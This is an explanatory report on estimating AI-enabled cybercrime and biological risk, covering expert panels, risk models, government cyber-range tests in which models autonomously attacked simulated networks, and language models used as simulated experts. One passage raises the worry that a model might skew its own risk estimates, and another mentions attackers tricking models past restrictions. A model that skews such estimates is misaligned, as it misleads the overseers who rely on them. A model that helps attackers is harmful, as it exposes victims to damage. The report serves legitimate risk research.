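| Fastest human time for the hardest puzzle solved | Group A | Group B |
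|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28%, 29% | 25.5%, 25.5%, 30% |
| 42 minutes | 35%, 41%, 45%, 45% | 27%, 28%, 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32%, 40%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55%, 60%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

Nobody's final answer for the hardest puzzle lies between 40% and 65%. The published range describes the uncertainty around an average of two opposing views. That average is similar to the average of 21 years for a panel split between 2 and 40 years.

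Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve the hardest puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought that the puzzles were isolated problems, whereas real malicious software has to handle many connected ones. Group B also thought that few criminals know how to get good results from a language model.

The two groups' answers may have diverged because members heard only the arguments made in their own group. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard the puzzle was and more about whether it resembled a real network. The five answers are therefore closer to two independent opinions than to five. The organisers separated the groups to keep the discussions manageable, but they could have brought everyone together at the end to see whether the groups still disagreed.

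Some participants also felt pressure to raise their estimate each time, because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. But two members of Group A lowered theirs at the third puzzle, which one of them considered more tedious than difficult. Others asked how well the company was defended, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle reliably or only once. These details could each change the answer considerably, and Murray and colleagues recommend specifying them in future studies.

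### From one step to a yearly total

The larger study appeared in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models, for attackers ranging from amateur fraudsters to the most capable states. Each model calculates the expected damage per year:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

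The researchers first estimated these four factors for a world where AI gives attackers no significant help. They drew on crime statistics, security companies' reports and case studies, and one expert reviewed each model. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. The tasks came from Cybench and from BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

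Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 approached, estimated the changes for one of the nine risk models, which covered ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Dividing the chance of success into steps gave the model ten factors, each of which needed an estimate for five levels of AI ability. Each expert therefore had to answer up to 50 questions in each of two rounds, using the four-point format and giving a reason for each answer. This can take weeks or months, so the researchers used language models to simulate the experts for the other eight risk models.

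They combined the panel's answers by Monte Carlo simulation. In each of thousands of runs, the computer picks an expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's probability distributions and multiplies the values. The results form a distribution for the yearly damage.

Multiplying the experts' best guesses would be simpler but misleading, because a best guess is usually the value that someone considers most likely, which can be far from the average. For quantities such as damage, the researchers use a distribution whose average is

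(a + 4m + b)/6,

where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely one and b the highest. Suppose an expert thinks that an attack most likely costs its victim $100,000, but could cost anything from $20,000 to $1.5 million. The average is then $320,000, more than three times the best guess. Most of the difference comes from the upper limit, which is probably the number the expert knows least about.

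The panel disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues point out that the scale could partly explain this, since two experts' probability estimates can differ by at most 100 percentage points, while their estimates of the number of attackers can differ by any amount.

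The researchers also checked whether experts with unusual answers gave wider ranges, as one might expect if they knew their colleagues disagreed. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts gave unusual answers and were still quite sure of them. They may have been right, since they may have known something the others didn't.

A few answers looked like mistakes. One expert's figure with AI was a third of the baseline without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Both answers could be sincere if the first expert thought AI would hinder the attackers and the second thought it would make no difference. An organiser could set up the questionnaire to flag such answers immediately so that the expert can confirm or correct them.

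### How disagreement compounds

An invented example shows what happens when experts multiply four factors. Two experts accept the same baseline but disagree about AI:

| | Without AI | Cautious expert, with AI | Worried expert, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 110 | 220 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 11 | 22 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 12% | 24% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
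| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $29 million | $465 million |

The worried expert's figure on each line is twice the cautious expert's, a moderate disagreement for such hard questions. But multiplying the four figures together makes the totals differ by a factor of 2⁴, or 16. The estimates of the damage that AI adds differ even more, with the cautious expert's at $9 million and the worried expert's at $445 million, nearly 50 times as much.

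The compounding is weaker if experts who give a high estimate for one factor often give a low estimate for another. If disagreements about the four factors were unrelated, and experts typically differed by a factor of 2 on each, their totals would typically differ by a factor of about 4, because the differences would partly cancel out. The simulation draws all its values from one expert at a time because mixing one expert's number of attackers with another's damage estimate would treat the disagreements as unrelated. If some experts are consistently more worried than others, this mixing would make the total look more certain than it is.

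In the real panel's results, the average yearly damage was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results, both for the AI of 2025 and for an AI that solves the hardest tasks, because a minority of very high results pulled it up. A median and the chance of exceeding some very large loss would be more informative than the average alone, which mostly reflects those extreme results. However, Murray and colleagues warn that their method isn't designed to estimate extreme losses well.

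### When the factors depend on each other

Multiplying the average probabilities for each step gives the correct chance of completing them all only if success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and have an 80% chance at every step, while the rest have a 20% chance. The average chance at each step is 50%, and multiplying five such steps gives 3%. But the skilled half complete all five steps 33% of the time, so the true figure for all attackers is about 16%. Novices in the Active Site trial also completed all the core tasks more often than multiplying the separate success rates would give.

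Murray and colleagues try to prevent this error by asking for the chance of success at each step given success at the one before. In the example, the right answers would be 50%, 68%, 76%, 79% and 80%, which rise because the attackers who reach the later steps are mostly the skilled ones. Multiplying these gives the correct 16%. The method works as long as the experts remember to picture only the attackers who are left, rather than everyone who started, and this is easy to forget partway through a list of 50 questions.

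Success is also a matter of degree, but the risk models treat each step as either a success or a failure. An attacker who prepares carefully has a better chance at later steps than one who barely completes the preparation. When the researchers assume that an early step always succeeds, they have to count any improvement AI makes to that step in the chances of success at later steps.

The four main factors can also affect one another. Suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year and succeed in 10% of them, which gives 100 successful attacks. AI then attracts another 100 less able groups, which also make ten attempts each but succeed in only 2% of them. The total rises to 120, but a model that doubled the number of groups without changing the chance of success would predict 200.

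If attacks became much more common, companies would spend more on security and might use AI to defend themselves, which could lower both the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. The study leaves out such reactions, partly because its researchers expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true at first but not after several years, so the model is better suited to estimating an early increase in damage than a lasting one.

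### What happened in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks on which an AI must carry out an attack from beginning to end. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues cite a more recent evaluation in which the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

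AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes one, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

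Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". This informal forecast had no date or probability, but it suggests that even the people who build the tests underestimate how fast AI is improving.

In the pilot's main disagreement, Group B doubted that solving separate puzzles meant much for real attacks, which involve many connected problems. The Astra models have now handled a long series of connected problems on a network whose weaknesses nobody had set up for them. They also did it without human help, so it matters less that few criminals know how to work with a language model. Group A's reasoning on both points looks better than it did in 2025.

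This doesn't mean that 70% was the right answer. OpenAI's safeguards were off during the test, which matches the pilot's assumption that criminals have full use of the model. But Thesis9 also notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error had given the model a head start. If the true success rate were 78%, a run of 12 successes would happen about 5% of the time, so the rate on this network is probably higher than that. The 12 attempts are much weaker evidence about other networks, where the model may fail.

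Nobody can score the pilot's estimates properly because nobody counts the criminal groups that try to develop malicious software and fail. The available evidence from real attacks is also less dramatic than the test results. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, a September post on a blog for security professionals, says attackers clearly use AI where it works well, such as in writing more convincing scam messages. But Sanabria had seen no increase in attacks on previously unknown flaws, and suspects criminals don't bother with them because old flaws still bring in enough money.

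This is one practitioner's impression from before the December test, but it illustrates why the risk model keeps its factors separate. AI can greatly increase the chance that a difficult attack would succeed without yet increasing the number of people who attempt one.

An organiser could make future estimates easier to check by also asking experts to predict performance on a test that is closer to a real attack than the benchmark is. In late 2025, for example, SaferAI could have asked how likely a model that solves all of Cybench would be to complete AISI's 32-step cyber range. The answers would already have been scored, and readers would know which experts were better at using results on Cybench's puzzles to predict performance on longer attacks.

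Linking the estimates to AI's abilities rather than to a year has turned out to be a good decision. AISI tracks progress by the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete, measured in the time human experts would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that projection too. Task length grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year at the slower rate and 5.9 at the faster one. A risk estimate for "the AI of late 2026" based on the slower rate would therefore have described a much weaker system, whereas an estimate for "an AI that can solve this task" still applies because it doesn't depend on the rate of progress.

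### When every model passes the test

A mapping from test scores to risk stops being useful once every new model gets the top score. The best models solved about 20% of Cybench in early 2025, 55–60% that autumn, and about 93% by July 2026. Anterola and colleagues ruled the benchmark out as an indicator because models could solve nearly all of it. The pilot's mapping gives the same result, 40–65%, for every model above that level. It could not reflect a change as large as the one between GPT-5.6 Sol, which never completed Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra, which completed it every time.

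Other tests have also reached their limits. SecurityWeek reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can exploit known flaws. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes a Stanford report's statement that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". BountyBench may have lasted longer. Anterola and colleagues still consider it unsaturated, but the best result they cite, 5 of 47 tasks, comes from a 2025 paper.

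FrontierCyber, a newer test by the security company Irregular, uses real software and hardware, and still separates the models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

A new expert panel could use this test, since even the best model has plenty of room to improve. But neither model did worse on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well at all three lower levels. This may be due to chance if there were few challenges, or the labels may reflect what is hard for people rather than for AI. The second explanation would be a problem for SaferAI's method, which requires experts to assume that a model able to solve one task can also solve every task ranked below it.

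A range has a different weakness, in that its success rate can jump. On Zero Energy, it rose from 0% to 100% between one OpenAI model and the next, so experts would have no intermediate results to judge. The time and cost of a successful run would be more informative, because they can keep falling after the success rate reaches 100%. The organisers would also have to set a fixed computing budget, because results depend on it. On The Last Ones, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) improved results by up to 59%, and Anterola and colleagues saw no sign of a limit to the gains.

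Researchers have to ask the experts again for each new test, because estimates based on Cybench don't show how FrontierCyber scores relate to crime. A panel takes weeks or months, and a test may stay useful for less than a year, so the mapping could be out of date soon after it is finished.

### Why biology is harder to anchor

In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues applied SaferAI's method to both cyber and biological attacks, in order to propose common safety thresholds for AI companies. They found far more data for cyber attacks:

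| What the risk model needs | Cyber attacks | Biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| How often people attack | Breach reports and police statistics | Sophisticated modern attacks are almost unknown |
| How often they succeed | Incident data and tests on cyber ranges | Nobody has observed a complete attack of this kind |
| Harm per success | Victims' reported losses and surveys | Hypothetical numbers of casualties |

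Next year's statistics can show whether an expert overestimated the number of ransomware attacks, but there is no comparable check on a biologist's estimate of how likely a novice is to complete a biological attack. Anterola and colleagues conclude that expert judgment can make the biological estimates more careful, but that nothing can validate them against attacks that have never happened.

A baseline of zero also creates a mathematical problem. Experts on ransomware can say that AI would raise the number of attacks by 50%, but any percentage increase on zero is still zero. For an attack that nobody has yet attempted, experts have to estimate the number of attackers from scratch. Murray and colleagues had the same difficulty with entirely new kinds of cyberattack.

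For an attack's chance of success, Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that covers a whole attack the way cyber ranges do, and no published panel that estimated every stage against a clear baseline in a form that several companies had accepted. They could therefore propose a concrete minimum threshold for cyber risk, but for biology they could only describe the evidence that such a threshold would need. Under the cyber threshold, companies would have to add safeguards once a model can complete The Last Ones at a fixed computing budget, as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did in spring 2026.

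The structure of the biological model is uncertain too. Physical work may limit an attacker however good the AI's advice is, which would keep the overall chance of success low. But if there are two ways to complete a stage, each with a 10% chance of success, an attacker who can try both has a 19% chance. A panel that considers only one route for each stage would underestimate the risk.

The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate, because the cyber data are also poor. Murray and colleagues note that criminals reveal little about their failures and that companies often keep quiet about attacks. Estimates of the total damage vary widely. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, while Anterola and colleagues use a worldwide estimate of $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The worldwide estimate is broader because it includes unreported losses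 and spending on defence. Two panels would still reach very different totals if one were told to start from the FBI figure and the other from the worldwide estimate.

The baseline without AI is also becoming harder to update. SaferAI's figures come mostly from years when few criminals used AI, but newer crime statistics mix attacks with and without AI. Biology also has better evidence on uplift, because the Active Site trial measured it directly. The ranges test AI working alone, so they don't show how much it would add to what a criminal group can already do.

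### Whether to use the numbers

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now. They published the figures partly so that other experts could identify which estimates they disagree with, and they think the results may already help people decide which risks to deal with first. But such a ranking is reliable only if the errors are similar from one scenario to the next, and here nine people judged one scenario while language models judged the rest.

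Some decisions don't need an exact figure. After the December range test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The Centre could give this advice without knowing whether AI would add 10% or 100% to the cost of cybercrime. A government deciding how much to spend on defence, or whether to restrict a model, would want at least a rough estimate.

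Analysts can use uncertain numbers by checking whether a decision would change anywhere within their range. Anterola and colleagues calculate that public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime. They compare this with $1 billion, the damage at which Californian law treats a single incident as catastrophic. If baseline worldwide damage were $100 billion instead of $500 billion, the added damage would fall to about $14 billion, still well above $1 billion.

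This makes the conclusion about public access fairly robust to errors in the baseline, but not to other errors. The researchers chose the increases due to AI as illustrative assumptions, and they compare a yearly total, mostly from small crimes, with a limit for one large incident. Their result for restricted access is much less stable. To keep the added damage below $1 billion, restrictions would have to cut attackers' effective use of the model to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Nobody has shown that existing restrictions achieve this, so a regulator would first have to measure how often attackers get past identity checks, steal accounts or trick the model into helping them.

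## Using language models in place of experts

SaferAI used human experts for only one of its nine cyber risk models, mainly because of the cost. A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and a specialist may charge several hundred dollars an hour. A single risk model can contain hundreds of quantities, and SaferAI's nine needed thousands of estimates. Language models can supply these in minutes, and an organiser can ask them again whenever an assumption changes. Most of the evidence on how good their answers are comes from cybersecurity, with much less from the natural sciences.

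### How Scalable Delphi works

Lorenz and Fritz developed Scalable Delphi, a version of the Delphi method in which language models fill every role:

1. The organiser writes the question, a briefing with the evidence, and descriptions of five imaginary experts, called personas. A cyber panel might include a malware analyst from an antivirus laboratory and a former intelligence analyst.
2. Five copies of one model each receive a persona and the briefing. Each produces an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons, without access to the others' answers.
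3. Another copy acts as mediator. It summarises the spread of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without naming personas or recommending a number.
4. Each persona receives the summary and revises or confirms its estimate.
5. The organiser combines the final estimates, usually by taking the mean or median. For percentiles, Lorenz and Fritz average the personas' distributions with equal weights.

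Rerunning SaferAI's pilot study this way with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69. The larger ransomware study took 11 minutes and cost about $11.

### Tests against known answers

Lorenz and Fritz first tested the method on numbers they could check, since nobody can look up how often a hypothetical attack would succeed. They removed one AI system's score at a time from the results of three cybersecurity benchmarks and had five personas estimate it from the other scores. The table shows the results for GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with errors in percentage points.

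| Benchmark | Correlation with true scores | Average error | Error from guessing the other systems' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 and 0.95 | 5.7 and 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 and 0.98 | 4.5 and 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 and 0.93 | 5.6 and 4.9 | 16.7 |

The BountyBench correlations are less impressive than they look. The benchmark has three kinds of task, and AI systems do far better at repairing flaws than at finding them. Simply guessing the average for each kind of task gives a correlation of 0.79, and within a single kind the panels' correlation was only 0.71.

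The models might have memorised some Cybench scores, because an early version of the benchmark was public before their training ended. But when Lorenz and Fritz asked the models for the scores without supplying any other results, the average errors were 19 points for GPT-5.1 and 13 for Opus 4.1, far larger than in the main test.

When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the benchmark and the AI systems, the correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym. Guessing near the average of the remaining scores can produce a negative correlation, because removing a high score lowers that average and so makes the guess low when the answer is high.

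Restoring the systems' names brought back most of the accuracy, while describing the benchmark barely helped. Lorenz and Fritz count this in the method's favour, since a good estimator should improve when it gets relevant information. It also means the test mostly measures knowledge of which AI systems are strong. A model with that knowledge can place a missing score between two known ones, but for a molecular assembler there are no known scores to place an estimate between. On CyberGym, the largest error came when the missing system had outperformed all the others, so the panel had to extrapolate beyond the results it had, as a panel on an unbuilt technology always must.

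The personas' ranges were also too narrow to rely on. They contained the true score in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz hadn't asked for ranges with a fixed probability, and they warn against reading the ranges as confidence intervals. If an organiser treated them as 90% ranges, the personas would get very poor calibration scores. In Cooke's classical model, an expert whose 90% ranges contained 12 of 20 true values, with hits and misses each split evenly above and below the medians, would score about 0.006.

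All these tests used a single round of estimates, so they don't show whether the mediator's summary and the revision improve accuracy.

### Comparisons with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also reran three studies that had used human experts. In SaferAI's pilot on malicious software, GPT-5.1's estimates differed by an average of 5 percentage points from those of Group A, the more worried of the two human groups. The two groups differed by 17 points. Opus 4.1 mostly gave higher estimates than either human group. Nobody knows which group was right, so close agreement with one of them is weak evidence of accuracy.

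In the ransomware study, the models stayed close to the human medians on probabilities but not on counts. These are the final medians for an AI that can solve the hardest benchmark tasks:

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

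Opus 4.1's total is 13 times the human total and 19 times GPT-5.1's, though these totals are rough because they come from multiplying medians. The models' written reasons don't explain the gap between them, because both listed the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated criminal market, but put very different numbers on them.

The ice-sheet study applied the method to another field, although the published results may have been in the models' training data. Lorenz and Fritz compared five personas, including a Greenland glacier specialist and an Antarctic geophysicist, with the 14 usable sets of human answers. They describe the models as close to the experts for early dates and less close for later ones. Yet in the warmer scenario, both models' medians for 2050 were about 65 mm of sea-level rise, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was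 still near half the human one, while Opus 4.1's had closed the gap and was 2.6 times GPT-5.1's.

Lorenz and Fritz then ran the GPT-5.1 panel again with observations made after 2018 added to the briefing. The medians fell by 11 to 28%, and the one for 2300 in the warmer scenario dropped from 1,178 to 941 mm. A human panel would have needed new workshops to take in the same evidence. But the size of the change is hard to justify, and Lorenz and Fritz don't claim it is right. The new observations covered two to five years and showed the ice sheets within a fraction of a millimetre of their earlier trend, which is weak evidence about the year 2300. An organiser could run each briefing several times to measure how much the medians vary by chance.

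### Finding an ambiguous question

One gap between the human and model estimates in the ransomware study came from the wording of the question. The worksheet included a 30% chance that a victim pays, an average payment of $550,000 among those who do, and a question about the average ransom. The human experts started from $550,000. With each model, four of the five personas multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing.

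Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the reasoning traces, the text a model generates before its answer. Opus 4.1 never mentioned the multiplication in its written reasons, so an organiser who read only those would have missed it. Lorenz and Fritz then reworded the question to cover only victims who pay. Every persona's estimates now started within 6% of $550,000, and GPT-5.1's median stayed within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability. The rewording removed the misunderstanding but left a real disagreement, as Opus 4.1's median rose to 1.7 times the human median at the highest level.

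The discussion round made the misunderstanding worse. One Opus 4.1 persona cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 solely because a summary showed it was an outlier. The GPT-5.1 persona in the same position kept its figure and suggested that the others had factored the chance of payment into theirs.

Testing a draft questionnaire may be the safest use of simulated experts today. For a few dollars, an organiser can run the questions past them, look for answers that fall into two clusters, and fix the wording before any chemist spends an afternoon answering it.

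### SaferAI's simulated experts

Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five personas. They ran only one round because a second didn't noticeably improve the estimates. They compared the results with those of their nine human experts on the ransomware model. The simulated probabilities differed from the human ones by less than 6% on average and by at most 15%. But the simulated estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and because these differences multiplied, the human experts' figures implied a much larger rise in total damage than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large.

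Opus 4.1 had given far higher counts than the same human panel. If these differences are errors, their direction depends on the model and the instructions, so no fixed correction would work for both sets of counts.

Simulated experts also gave too little weight to extreme outcomes. As the assumed AI became more capable, the human experts' combined distribution stretched further towards very large losses, but the simulated distribution did not. The longer tail makes sense because nobody has seen criminals use such systems.

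Narrow ranges can make AI appear to reduce the damage from attacks, and this happened in two of the nine risk models. Suppose the baseline damage per attack is most likely $100,000 but could be anything from $20,000 to $1.5 million, which averages $320,000 under SaferAI's formula. If a simulated expert then raises the most likely value to $120,000 but gives a range of only $60,000 to $300,000, the average falls to $140,000, even though the most likely damage has risen. The narrow ranges were only part of the cause in these two models, because some simulated experts also argued that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers.

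Some of the language models' estimates were lower for a stronger AI than for a weaker one, even though the instructions specified that the stronger one could do everything the weaker one could. Human answers rose more steadily. Murray and colleagues suggest that people may have kept their answers in order partly because they could see all the tasks at once.

### Five personas, one model

A panel is useful because its members make different mistakes, and personas add little of that variety. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. The mediator's summary reduced the gap between personas to 0.5 points but hardly changed the gap between models. Replacing the five specialist personas with five identical superforecaster personas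 moved the pilot's results by only 2 to 3 points.

If the personas' errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging five of them reduces the typical error by only 4%, compared with 55% for five independent experts. Organisers should therefore use models from several developers and keep the first-round answers. Lorenz and Fritz consider disagreement between models a better sign of uncertainty than the final spread of answers within a panel.

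### The mirror-bacteria test

Models learn mostly from published text, so they may repeat the prevailing opinion when it is wrong. The technical report on mirror bacteria allowed an unusual test of this, because its conclusions surprised most of its authors and were secret until December 2024. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) describes an experiment carried out before the report was published (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Twelve people with graduate training in biology, none of whom knew about the report, had an hour to predict what would happen if someone released mirror-image *E. coli*.

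| Who answered | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ten biologists with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search | 28.5 |
| Two biologists with web search only | 43.5 |
| A 2010 magazine article, graded for comparison | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted by Esvelt | 80 |
| The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, prompted by Esvelt | 5 |

A comparison group of two is far too small to show whether the model helped or hurt, since one lucky search could account for the difference. The experiment does suggest that this model didn't reliably lead biologists to the danger within an hour. Even if all ten missed it, a true success rate of up to about 26% would be consistent with that result by the usual 5% standard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the grading, which adds some doubt.

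The model could produce most of the report's conclusions, but its first answers included the false claim that mirror bacteria couldn't find suitable food, and most participants accepted it. When Esvelt did the exercise himself, he knew the claim was wrong and kept asking the model to give examples and reconsider. He tried not to give anything away but couldn't be sure he had succeeded. A simulated panel is in the same position as those participants, because it includes no one who knows which confident claims to challenge.

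The model dates from 2024, and newer ones may do much better. Mirror bacteria are no longer a clean test, because the report is now public and may be in newer models' training data.

### Other objections and replies

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 22 specialists who disagreed about simulated experts. One worry was that the method is circular, because an AI's estimates would be used to judge how dangerous AI is. A model that recognises such a task might also skew its answers. The problem is smaller for feasibility questions that specify the AI and ask only about the chemistry. It is unavoidable in estimates of uplift, so an organiser should also have people estimate at least a sample of the same quantities.

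Models also lack bench experience, and they can't learn from failed experiments that chemists never published. An organiser can partly fix this by asking chemists to write down their failed attempts and adding these notes to the briefing, though the models would still lack tacit skill. Running the panel with and without the notes would show how much they affect its answers.

Jackson and colleagues add that policymakers may distrust a simulated panel even if it is accurate, because human experts have an authority that software lacks. But they don't think the objections justify excluding language models, because suitable experts are scarce. They favour combining automated estimates with human oversight. For a synthetic cell, models could estimate the hundreds of minor quantities, and the organiser could then calculate which ones affect the result most and ask biochemists only about those.

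### How well AI forecasts

The strongest argument against the sceptics is AI's recent record on ordinary forecasting questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its continuously updated test. One system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which often require judgment about one-off events.

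The superforecasters gave their answers in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust for the difference statistically. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* to comparing improving AI systems with one old set of human forecasts. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, the company adds that most of the questions resolved so far are short-term.

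A newer contest avoids the first problem, because people and AI systems competed in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

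These results don't settle how well models would judge feasibility, which requires conditional forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI about a year earlier and found it significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement, think AI is still behind the best superforecasters, and are preparing a new test.

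AI systems also tend to underestimate AI, as people do. Alexander cites forecasts from summer 2026, when top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, so replacing people with models would not have corrected the error.

An organiser planning a panel on a new technology can get more relevant evidence by giving the models the same seed questions as the chemists, based on unpublished laboratory results. Cooke's scores would then show whether the models can predict chemistry results that aren't in the literature, and whether their ranges are wide enough.
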